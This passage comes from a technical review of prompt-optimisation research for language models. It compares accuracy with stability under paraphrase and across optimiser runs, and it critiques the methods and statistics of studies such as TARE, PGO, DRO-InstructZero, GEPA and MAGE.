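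Some of the loss also comes from incomplete search. The joint version was meant to maximise accuracy minus flip rate, but in three comparisons it scored lower on this measure than the accuracy-only version. The clearest case is Llama-4 Maverick on MS subtypes, where the score fell from 54.7 to 48.4. A better search would have found a prompt that scored at least as well as the accuracy-only one, so most of the 8.7-point loss in accuracy may not have been necessary for stability.

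The optimiser also chose its prompts on the same 50 examples used for the reported scores, so the loss could be smaller on new examples. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested neither code nor mathematics, so their average is weak evidence of the loss on a benchmark such as HumanEval or MATH.

### A stable prompt close to guessing

On the applicability task, Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, while its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. Because the objective weights the two measures equally, it rose from 0.16 to 0.25. An accuracy of 52.7% on a yes/no task is hardly better than random guessing. If the sample contains about as many "Yes" labels as "No" labels, a prompt that nearly always leads to the same answer would produce similar figures, like the constant pipeline in the ten-request example. Kolbeinsson and colleagues do not report how often the model answered "Yes", so this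 explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The joint prompt is more stable, but it may not be more accurate when someone rewords it. With only two possible answers, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the joint prompt's accuracy under paraphrase can be at most 52.7 + 3.6 = 56.3%. If flips affect right and wrong answers at the same rate, the accuracy-only prompt would lose 30.9% of its right answers (19.6 points) and correct 30.9% of its wrong ones (11.3 points). Its accuracy under paraphrase would then be about 55%, compared with 52.5% for the joint prompt.

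Under the same assumption, the joint prompts would score between 2.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher than the accuracy-only prompts under paraphrase, across the six yes/no comparisons. The stability term may have made answers more repeatable without making more of them right. The joint prompts would do better than this if flips mostly turned right answers wrong, which could happen where the accuracy-only prompt's lead came from lucky wording. Reporting accuracy on the paraphrases would have settled this, and measuring the flip rate already required those runs.

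Different weights would have avoided this outcome, because the accuracy-only prompt scores higher if a point of accuracy counts for more than 2.6 points of flip rate. A developer can also measure stability without optimising for it. Century Health, the company where Kolbeinsson and colleagues work, checks flip rates before releasing a new prompt and sends unstable prompts for further review.

### Instructions with higher scores and less spread

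Other research suggests that accuracy and stability improve together. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two changes of style, two with irrelevant background, two with vague or conditional wording and two with typos. Qwen-plus answered the originals and the variants, 132,000 prompts in total, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100 for accuracy, relevance and other qualities.

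For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its 11 scores. The best-fitting line was

$$\mu = 93.60 - 1.083\,\sigma,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.70, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.84. An instruction whose scores vary by 5 points has a predicted mean of 88, and one whose scores vary by 20 points has a predicted mean of 72. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that better prompts are more robust.

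However, the 12,000 instructions are different tasks, not rival prompts for the same one. Easy tasks tend to get good answers however they are worded, while hard ones may succeed under some wordings and fail under others. Differences in difficulty could therefore produce the correlation even if no rewrite of a given prompt improved both measures.

The calculation also links the mean and the standard deviation, because one low score can change both. If all 11 versions score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one version drops to 35, the mean falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to 16. Some of the spread may also come from the grading, because Grok-4-fast graded all 11 answers at once, with instructions to give different scores for even subtle differences.

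Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the prompts, which provides stronger evidence. They noticed that instructions with high, stable scores often contained technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They then built an agent that adds such wording to a prompt, and compared the original and revised prompts on 2,000 samples from each of six domains. The table shows the judge's scores.

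| Domain | Mean, original | Mean, revised | Spread, original | Spread, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The spread fell in every domain, while the mean rose in four, including code and mathematics, and fell in two. Xie and colleagues attribute the two declines to narrower instructions, which prevent some very good answers as well as bad ones. They conclude that robustness does not have to lower performance.

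For code and reasoning, the results support that conclusion only for prompts that nobody has optimised. They compare an ordinary prompt with an improved one, whereas the loss of accuracy is measured between two optimised prompts. A different agent, optimising only for quality, might have raised the code score above 83.2. The code scores also come from an LLM judge and a measure of text overlap, neither of which involves running the programs.

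The agent may also gain stability by changing the task. In one example, it turns "Write a python function to sort a list" into a request for the QuickSort algorithm, with rules for empty lists and for the form of the result. The programs become more alike because the new prompt excludes other methods, including Python's built-in sort, which would serve most users better. The revised prompt would score well on stability even if it led to a less useful program.

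### Consistency over repeated runs

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability Matters*, built a system called Promptor that uses a different kind of stability. A planner splits a task into subtasks and writes a prompt for each one. The system runs each prompt $N$ times without rewording it and converts the outputs $y_i$ to embeddings $v_i$. The prompt's semantic stability is the average similarity between pairs of outputs:

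$$S(p) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

If three outputs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the prompt scores 0.8. When a prompt scores below a set threshold, a reviewer agent looks for the unclear part (the role, the requirements, the background knowledge or the context) and rewrites it, repeating the process until the score reaches the threshold.

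Like the flip rate, this measure does not depend on whether the outputs are right. It is also imprecise for code, because a one-character difference between two programs can make one of them fail.

Chen and colleagues ran 2,000 prompts from their system six times each on GPT-4o and found a correlation of 0.73 between stability and success rate. Part of this correlation could arise even if stability doesn't cause success, because correct answers to the same question tend to agree, so easy subtasks score well on both measures.

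They also removed parts of the system one at a time on 50 multi-step coding tasks from HumanEval, with five runs per task. The full system was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% without the reviewer and 83% with a token-based consistency measure in place of semantic stability.

The 14-point gain from the reviewer is large, but it reflects ordinary error correction as well as stability, because the reviewer also adds missing requirements when a subtask fails. The 8-point difference between the two consistency measures is more specific, because the reviewer is present both times, and it suggests that the choice of measure matters. Chen and colleagues did not test a reviewer that aims only for correct results, so their experiment cannot show whether accuracy would have been higher without the stability threshold.

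Promptor was competitive on broader tests but did not lead on all of them. It scored 0.94 on HumanEval, against 0.95 for the coding system EvoMAC. It tied with Data Interpreter at 0.63 on difficult MATH problems and scored 0.88 on data analysis, against Data Interpreter's 0.95. These systems differ in many ways besides their treatment of stability.

Chen and colleagues also claim to prove that stability is necessary for a multi-agent system to work well. They represent the output of agent $i$ as a number $x_i$ and the system's output as a weighted sum $s$, with weights $w_i$. For the output $\hat{s}$ that the planner intended, they derive

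$$P(|s - \hat{s}| \ge \epsilon) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-\epsilon^2}{2\sum_i w_i^2\, \mathrm{Var}(x_i)}\right).$$

At most, this would show that low variance is sufficient for a small deviation. Showing that it is necessary would require proving that high variance always leads to a large deviation. The bound also assumes that the agents' average outputs match the planner's intention, so it doesn't cover an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

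Even with that assumption, the formula fails for rare large errors. Suppose a single agent with a weight of 1 has an error of +1 in 0.5% of runs, −1 in another 0.5%, and zero otherwise. Its variance is 0.01, so the formula gives an upper bound of $2e^{-50}$, which is practically zero, on the chance of an error of size 1, but the actual chance is 1%. The case for Promptor therefore depends on the experiments.

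### How a correlation can coexist with a loss

Accuracy and stability can rise together over a wide range of prompts even when the most accurate prompt is not the most stable. The six invented prompts below are all for the same task.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | Accuracy minus flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| B | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 20 | 50 |
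| E | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| F | 84 | 14 | 70 |

The correlation between accuracy and flip rate is −0.98, stronger than in any of these studies. But an accuracy-only optimiser still picks F, while a joint optimiser with equal weights picks E, which is 4 points less accurate. Prompts A to D produce most of the correlation but don't affect that difference, because neither optimiser would return them. An optimiser that starts from A can improve both measures at every step until it reaches E, where it has to choose between accuracy and stability.

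The revisions by Xie and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues may have worked like the early steps, by making vague prompts clearer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared prompts that an optimiser had already selected, where accuracy and stability are more likely to conflict. Consistent with this, their separate test of rival prompts for Llama 3 70B found that prompts with similar accuracy on the applicability task had very different flip rates, and some of the accurate ones were unstable. When they compared models instead of prompts, the larger models tended to be more accurate and more stable.

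Earlier correlations between accuracy and sensitivity also mixed different kinds of comparison. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) reported a correlation of −0.88, pooled over models, prompts and datasets. In the same experiments, chain-of-thought prompts had about the same accuracy as a basic prompt but higher sensitivity. *ProSA* (2024) found that models' average performance and sensitivity were roughly linearly related on HumanEval, but on MATH all the models performed poorly and showed some sensitivity.

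*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models on HumanEval requests reworded to suggest different emotions and personalities, such as a frustrated or a confident programmer. It describes performance and stability as largely decoupled, based on a rank correlation of −0.43 that was not statistically significant. With only 14 models, the data are also compatible with a strong relation, so they don't establish that the two are decoupled. The comparison also doesn't show which prompt to choose for one model.

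A small study by Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, comes closer to that choice, and includes mathematics. It took 20 hand-written prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU and scored them on several random samples of questions. One selection rule took the prompt with the highest average score. The other took the highest value of

$$\bar{s}_i - z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}},$$

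where $\bar{s}_i$ is prompt $i$'s average score over $K$ samples, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $z$, set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. Both rules chose from the same prompts, and Du and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample that neither rule had used.

Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the penalty left accuracy unchanged in eight, raised it in six and lowered it in four. The average change was +1.2 points on GSM8K and −0.3 on MMLU. The largest gain was from 22.8% to 31.2%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, but it is weak evidence because the scores varied by about 13 points between samples. The largest loss was 2.4 points. The penalty applies to variation between sets of questions, so a prompt that does equally well on every set may still fail when someone rewords it.

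## Prompt search against the worst paraphrase

An optimiser can test a prompt's robustness to rewording by searching for the paraphrase that lowers its score the most. *Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving), a prompt optimiser that judges each candidate prompt by its worst paraphrase. In 40 comparisons on reasoning tasks, TARE's prompts scored higher than those of TextGrad, an accuracy-only optimiser, 36 times and tied four times. These scores use the final prompt as written, so they show no loss of clean accuracy. The experiments don't establish why accuracy didn't fall, or how much stability TARE gained.

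### The min-max objective

TARE looks for the prompt $p$ that solves

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_{p' \in B(p,\,\rho)} L(p'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible prompts, $L(p')$ is the loss under prompt $p'$ (here, the share of wrong answers) and $B(p, \rho)$ contains the prompts that mean nearly the same as $p$. The inner maximum finds the most damaging paraphrase, and the outer minimum chooses the prompt whose most damaging paraphrase does the least damage. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that prefers network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in a number, so an LLM judges which paraphrases are close enough. In practice, the radius $\rho$ is an instruction to keep the changes minor.

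This objective has no weights to set and penalises only errors, unlike the one that Kolbeinsson and colleagues used. In the earlier example of three prompts, it corresponds to $m = 1$ and selects Prompt 2. The drawback is that a single bad paraphrase determines the score, even if nobody would ever write it.

### One round of the search

Wan and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt for counting objects. The prompt contains a role ("a helpful counting assistant"), a statement of the task, and instructions to think step by step and give "only the final numerical answer". Each round uses a batch of three training questions.

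1. An LLM writes three paraphrases of the current prompt. One of them replaces "helpful" with "supportive" and "count" with "tally", and asks for "just the final numerical result".
2. The model that the prompt is for answers the three questions under each paraphrase. TARE picks the paraphrase with the highest loss.
3. An optimiser LLM receives the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, both losses and a critique of the paraphrase's failures. It writes one new prompt that should avoid them.
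4. TARE tests three fresh paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the new one. It keeps the prompt whose worst paraphrase has the lower loss.
5. TARE accepts a new prompt only if its worst paraphrase also does better than the previous one on a separate validation set. Otherwise it tests more paraphrases or restricts them to smaller changes.

To illustrate the aim of this search, Wan and colleagues suggest that "Count the items below" might score well but fail when reworded, while "List the items one by one and count them" keeps working. The longer prompt describes a procedure, which most paraphrases would preserve.

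Step 4 is noisy because it uses only three questions. Suppose each of three paraphrases yields correct answers to 90% of questions, with independent errors. All nine answers are right in only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of batches. In the other 61%, at least one paraphrase scores below 100% by chance, and the prompt may lose to another that happened to score higher. Step 5 corrects many such mistakes, because the validation sets have 100 to 300 questions.

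The formula for step 4 also leaves out the loss of the candidate prompt itself. TARE selects a prompt by how its paraphrases perform, so a prompt's unusually good wording does not count in its favour at this step.

### Stricter limits on format rules

TARE treats all parts of a prompt alike, although some tolerate rewording better than others. A paraphrase that weakens the rule about the final answer can make the scoring software reject correct answers. A variant, ATARE, therefore has an LLM sort the parts into three tiers before paraphrasing starts.

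| Tier | In the counting prompt | Permitted change | Example of a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | "provide only the final numerical answer" | Minimal | "give just the final number" |
| Method | "Think step by step" | Moderate | "First reason through the counting carefully" |
| Style | "a helpful counting assistant" | Free | "a cheerful counter" |

Each part $j$ has a sensitivity weight $w_j$, and the probability of editing it is proportional to $(1/w_j)^\beta$, with $\beta \ge 1$. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three tiers and $\beta = 1$, about 11% of edits would affect the constraint, 22% the method and 67% the style. The published prompts contain no such numbers, only instructions for an LLM to make minimal, moderate or creative changes. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wan and colleagues instead learned the weights from how much the loss rose when each part changed.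 In the final version, they assume that constraints are always the most sensitive, which saves computation but could be wrong for an unusual prompt.

ATARE's worst case is milder than TARE's because ATARE avoids large changes to the part of the prompt that is easiest to break. ATARE therefore suits a developer who will keep the format rule fixed and let colleagues adapt the tone, but it gives less assurance to one who expects other people to rewrite the whole prompt.

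### Results against TextGrad

Wan and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K and on three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for earlier models. The three tasks are counting objects, working out when a person was free, and tracking five objects through a series of swaps. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases and the new prompts. The table shows clean accuracy on two of the four tasks, with GPT-4o as the optimiser. The "Unoptimised" column gives accuracy with a standard instruction to think step by step.

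| Task | Model | Unoptimised | TextGrad | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 72.9 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 88.6 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.9 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 94.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9 | 84.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Shuffled objects | GPT-3.5 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
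| Shuffled objects | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 82.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 | 93.7 |
| Shuffled objects | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Shuffled objects | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 93.5 |
| Shuffled objects | Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 67.7 |

Averaged over all four tasks and five models, TARE beat TextGrad by 2.3 points with GPT-4o as the optimiser and by 2.9 points with Claude. ATARE beat TextGrad by 3.6 and 3.7 points. The gains were smallest on GSM8K, at about one point for either method. Where all methods have the same score, as for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, probably none of them improved on the starting prompt.

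Many of the gains are small for the size of the tests. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks have 100 test questions each, so TARE's gain of 2 points for Llama 3 8B on shuffled objects means two more right answers. On GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, the gain of 2.1 points for GPT-3.5 could also be due to chance. A single run on 100 questions can't produce a score such as 67.7%, so the figures are presumably averages over several runs, but Wan and colleagues don't report the number of runs or the spread. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single gain, even though the comparisons share the same questions.

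ATARE scored higher than TARE in 24 of the 40 comparisons and lower in seven. Four of those seven were on GSM8K, so the advantage of protecting format rules doesn't clearly extend to school mathematics.

Wan and colleagues also applied ATARE to answers instead of prompts. An LLM identifies the flaw in a solution, writes other versions of the same flaw and uses the worst one to revise the solution. On GPQA and college physics questions, this scored 0.5 to 3.0 points higher than TextGrad with three models. But the published instructions state that the solution is incorrect. Using them only on wrong solutions would require knowing the correct answers, and using them on every solution would mislead the LLM about the correct ones. The paper does not explain how Wan and colleagues handled this.

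### Why no accuracy loss appears

One possible reason is regularisation. The searches used only 36 training questions, and testing paraphrases may have kept TARE from choosing prompts that scored well because of lucky wording.

A larger search budget alone could produce the same result. All the optimisers ran for 12 rounds with three questions per round, but TARE tests nine paraphrases in each round, three in step 2 and six in step 4. TARE therefore needs 324 answers, while an optimiser that tests only its current prompt needs 36. These counts exclude the validation runs in step 5. Wan and colleagues do not compare TARE, in either the main text or the appendix, with a version of TextGrad that had the same number of model calls.

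The TARE experiments varied the number of paraphrases per prompt from one to eight. Accuracy rose slightly up to three and then levelled off, so TARE gains little from testing more than three. With only one paraphrase, there is no worst case to choose, but accuracy fell only a little. This suggests that testing any paraphrase may help almost as much as finding the worst one. But TARE leads TextGrad by only two or three points, so a small fall could remove most of that lead. The same is true of the loss of less than 5% reported when a weaker model wrote the paraphrases.

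The baseline, TextGrad (2024), may also be weak. It revises a prompt using an LLM's criticism of the latest answers. TARE's optimiser also sees a second version of the prompt and that version's failures, which might lead to better revisions even without a worst-case selection rule. Revolve, a newer method in the comparison, did no better than TextGrad on average, and Wan and colleagues did not test GEPA.

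In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell when the search for damaging paraphrases, the optimiser's information about both prompts, or the validation step was removed. Removing the paraphrase search also removes model calls and feedback, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of optimising for the worst paraphrase. A better control would keep every call but select prompts by their average loss across paraphrases, or by their own loss. Without that control, the results show that a search against paraphrases can find accurate prompts, but not how much accuracy is lost by making prompts stable.

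Wan and colleagues also don't report the size of the stability gain. They claim in their abstract that the prompts preserve accuracy under paraphrasing, but neither their main results nor their appendix includes a table of accuracy on paraphrased prompts. TARE computes such scores in every round, so reporting them for the final prompts would have taken little extra work.

All five tested models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may gain less from this kind of search, since paraphrases hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 when Romanou and colleagues tested it, although they paraphrased questions rather than standing instructions. TARE's evaluation includes no code tasks, and there seem to be no published replications on code or on newer models.

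### Searching with damaged task inputs

PGO (Pseudo Gradient Optimization), the earlier method of Shi and colleagues, perturbs the task input rather than the prompt during the search. It combines typos and stray text in a single input, because these changes hardly interfere with each other. It makes separate versions of the input for synonyms, paraphrases and changes of sentence structure. An LLM then compares the perturbed inputs with the originals, writes general guidance on the differences and uses it to revise the prompt. PGO keeps the revision with the best total score over the perturbation types and repeats the process five times.

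The researchers tested the prompts with GPT-3.5 on PertBench, their benchmark of perturbed inputs. The table averages the scores over both groups of perturbations. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary, and SARI compares a simplified sentence with the original and with reference versions. The classification averages come from the 12 individual scores per method, because the paper's average for PGO (73.2%) doesn't match them.

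| Method | Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Simplification (SARI) | Classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 15.0 | 36.6 | 72.9% |
| EvoPrompt, an accuracy-only optimiser | 17.4 | 45.6 | 50.0% |
| Search with perturbed examples added | 11.8 | 44.6 | 72.2% |
| PGO without the perturbation stage | 18.2 | 45.5 | 70.7% |
| PGO | 21.6 | 46.8 | 74.3% |

Simply adding perturbed examples to the search produced worse prompts than PGO on every task, and on summarisation and classification they did worse than even a hand-written prompt. Shi and colleagues suspect that so many kinds of perturbation at once kept the LLM from recognising what they had in common. PGO makes the differences explicit, which may explain its advantage.

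PGO's prompts may also just be better summarisation prompts. Prompts optimised for one group of perturbations did about as well on the other, with ROUGE-1 changing from 21.9 to 21.3 in one direction and from 21.3 to 21.4 in the other. If PGO had mainly taught the model to handle a particular kind of perturbation, the scores should have fallen further. The main results cover only perturbed inputs, so they don't measure the effect on clean accuracy. None of the tasks involves code or mathematics.

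Fine-tuning research has found similar difficulties with mixed or hard examples. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) argues that training on several paraphrases at once makes their updates interfere. Two methods that reduce this interference nearly halved the variation between wordings, with little loss of overall accuracy. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) includes an experiment that trained models on the paraphrase with the highest loss, and performance fell for every model. TARE instead uses its worst paraphrase as a test and a source of feedback, and never has to adopt it as the prompt.

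### Searching against a different mix of tasks

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the min-max idea to the tasks themselves. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, looks for the instruction $v$ that solves

$$\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \; \inf_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(D)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim Q}\big[h(f([v; X]), Y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of instructions, $f$ is the model, $X$ is a task input, $Y$ is its correct answer, and $h$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\mathcal{U}(D)$ contains all task mixes close enough to the original mix $D$. An instruction's score is its lowest accuracy on any of these mixes.

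Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. With one instruction, the pipeline solves 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, an average of 70%. With another, it solves 72% and 66%, an average of 69%. If the share of hard tasks can rise to 70%, accuracy falls to 62% with the first instruction but only to 67.8% with the second. The robust search therefore chooses the second and gives up one point of accuracy on the original mix. Because the wording of each task stays the same, this protects against a change in what users ask for, but not against rewording of their requests.

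DRO-InstructZero adds this objective to InstructZero, an optimiser in which one model turns a list of numbers into an instruction, a second model tries the instruction out, and a statistical procedure proposes the next list. Average accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with gains on 18 tasks, no change on eight and losses on six. Accuracy on correcting faulty programs rose from 50% to 60%, but accuracy fell on two reasoning tasks, from 48% to 38% on object counting and from 38% to 30% on a task about algorithms.

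These figures should be read with caution. In the abstract, accuracy on rewriting informal text rises from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but in the full results it rises from 63% to 68%. Most cells are blank in the tables meant to isolate the effect of the robust objective. The implementation also shifts weight between two tasks at a time, which is a different test from varying the inputs within one task.

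*Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports more careful measurements of an earlier method, GPO. GPO starts with labelled examples from a source dataset and unlabelled inputs from a target dataset. It labels the target inputs with several prompts and keeps the labels on which enough prompts agree. It then runs APE, an ordinary prompt optimiser, on both datasets together. This optimises average performance on the combined data, not performance in the worst case. The table compares GPO with APE run on the source data alone, using GPT-3.5 and averaging over five runs. The scores are accuracies, except for the reading task, which uses F1.

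| Source → target | Source, APE | Source, GPO | Target, APE | Target, GPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and business reviews → product reviews | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| Social questions → science questions | 75.6 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 78.7 |
| Reading, numerical answers → text answers | 51.9 | 52.2 | 20.1 | 27.7 |

Performance improved on all three targets, and the changes on the source data, between −0.6 and +1.1 points, are within the variation between runs. On the reading task, though, a hand-written prompt beat GPO on both datasets, scoring 54.9 and 37.1. Very few of the automatic labels for the text answers were correct, so the search had little reliable information.

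Another result from Li and colleagues supports regularisation as an explanation for accuracy gains. A prompt that APE optimised on the science questions scored 79.9% on the social questions, 4.3 points higher than the prompt it optimised on the social questions themselves. The science questions have a more varied vocabulary and include much of the wording in the social questions, which may have kept the search from producing an overly specific prompt.

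## Variation between optimisation runs and what a peak score means

Optimisers such as GEPA make random choices, so their final scores can vary between runs. Many papers report one score per method without estimating this variation. If that score is the best of several runs, it overstates what a developer should expect from a single run.

### The best of five runs

Suppose the scores of separate runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of five runs lies below a given value only if all five do. On a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of this is $\Phi(z)^5$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that one draw lies below $z$. Differentiating gives the density of the best score, and its expected value is

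$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 5\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^4\,dz \approx 1.163,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. The best of five runs is therefore $\mu + 1.16\sigma$ on average. If an optimiser's runs average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, its best score will be about 65.8%. Against the average score of an equally good optimiser, it will seem to lead by 5.8 points.

The gap grows with the number of runs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a factor of 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16.

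A developer can run an optimiser five times and keep the best prompt, so part of the lead may be real. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, and scoring them on a limited set of tasks adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ points. On average, $4^2/5^2 = 64\%$ of the winner's 5.8-point lead over an average run, or 3.7 points, is real, and the other 2.1 points will disappear on new tasks. Hu and Tang apply the same relation, which comes from animal breeding, to choosing between rewrites of a prompt.

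### Average score and spread in MAGE

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, examines how parts of an optimiser affect its average score and its variation between runs. MAGE adds three parts to a loop like GEPA's: a memory of earlier prompts, a step that selects candidates by accuracy, length and safety, and an evaluator that the system recalibrates during the search. Singh tested the full system and versions with only one of the parts on hard arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, using gpt-4o-mini with 30 problems for training and 50 for testing. According to the paper, the last row of the table covers three runs and every other row covers five.

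| Prompt or optimiser | Test accuracy, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt, unchanged | 62.4 ± 2.7 |
| Fixed step-by-step prompt for mathematics | 70.0 ± 2.5 |
| GEPA | 34.0 ± 7.0 |
| MAGE, evaluator only | 35.5 ± 2.8 |
| MAGE, selection only, three candidates | 39.3 ± 4.7 |
| MAGE, memory only | 44.0 ± 12.5 |
| MAGE, full | 46.4 ± 7.3 |
| MAGE, selection only, five candidates | 55.6 ± 17.5 |

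The best run of full MAGE scored 60.0%, which is 13.6 points above its average. The standard deviation was 7.3 points, so one would expect the best of five runs to score about 8.5 points above the average. Reporting only this run would have made MAGE look far better than it usually was.

In Singh's results, going from three candidates to five raised average accuracy by 16.3 points and the standard deviation by a factor of 3.7, so the variance rose about 14-fold. In the headline finding, Singh gives the accuracy gain as 21.6 points, which is the lead over GEPA, and applies the factor of 3.7 to the variance.

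Even the corrected figures are uncertain. For normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the measured value to six times it. The five-candidate average of 55.6% also doesn't fit the stated design, because scores on 50 problems are multiples of 2%, and three of them can average 55.3% or 56.0% but nothing in between. Three runs on 30 problems could average 55.6%, and scores of 40%, 46.7% and 80% would reproduce both the average and the spread. If that happened, the two versions were tested on different numbers of problems, and one very good run produced most of the gain.

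Singh also argues that the parts interact in ways that their separate spreads cannot predict. Singh adds the standard deviations of GEPA and the evaluator-only version to get 9.8, and contrasts this with the full system's 7.3. But for independent sources the variances add, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7.0^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 7.5$. On this comparison, the full system varied about as much as it would if the parts were independent.

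### Fixed prompts that beat the optimisers

Among the optimisers in the table, a higher average mostly comes with a wider spread. The evaluator-only, three-candidate, full and five-candidate versions of MAGE form a Pareto front. But the starting prompt has a higher average and a narrower spread than all four, so a developer who chose any of them would end up with a worse pipeline than before the search. The fixed step-by-step prompt beats the starting prompt.

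The evaluator-only version is the most stable of the optimisers that changed the prompt, but its average is 27 points below the starting prompt's. Its spread is 2.8, almost the same as the starting prompt's 2.7. Since the starting prompt's text never changes, the evaluator-only version's search may add almost no variation of its own. OPRO, an older optimiser that receives only the scores of earlier prompts, returned the starting prompt in every run. Like the constant pipeline in the ten-request example, it was perfectly consistent and achieved nothing, although here keeping the starting prompt was better than optimising it.

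Singh blames GEPA's fall in test accuracy from 62.4% to 34.0% on overfitting to the small training set. With 30 problems, a few similar failures can dominate the feedback, and the LLM may write rules for them that lower accuracy on other problems. However, the training scores don't fit this explanation well. Singh published them for only one run, in which GEPA's training accuracy rose from 33.3% to only 40.0%, close to its average test score. The starting prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The training problems may be much harder, or the software may have scored the fixed and optimised prompts differently.

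Singh also reimplemented GEPA and ran it for three rounds of three candidates, so the result is weak evidence about the released optimiser. It is still a good reason to test a fixed prompt before starting a search. Singh's results for MIPROv2, a DSPy optimiser that searches over instructions and examples, support the same precaution. A step-by-step template scored 71.1%, with a spread of 8.3 points, before MIPROv2 optimised it and 68.9%, with a spread of 11.3 points, afterwards.

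On a set of logic puzzles, MAGE showed no clear trade-off between average score and spread. The starting prompt and GEPA both averaged 79.2%, while the versions of MAGE averaged between 80.0% and 82.8%. Of the MAGE versions, the one with three candidates had the highest average and the smallest spread, 2.7 points.

### GEPA in its own paper and in later tests

Agrawal and colleagues reported large gains for GEPA on six benchmarks, including competition mathematics, questions that require several documents, and tasks with strict format rules. Their main tables do not show how much scores varied between runs. Chen (2026) later ran the same optimisers on the same benchmarks in *Simplicity Goes Far*. The table shows average accuracy.

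| Model | Tested by | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Agrawal and colleagues | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Chen | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agrawal and colleagues | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chen | 51.1 | 57.6 | 62.5 |

GEPA gained between 9.6 and 12.2 points on average, and it beat the unoptimised prompt in all 24 combinations of study, model and benchmark. Singh's result is therefore an exception, but the starting prompts in these tests were minimal. One contains only an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary. A carefully written fixed prompt might have closed part of the gap, as it did in Singh's experiment.

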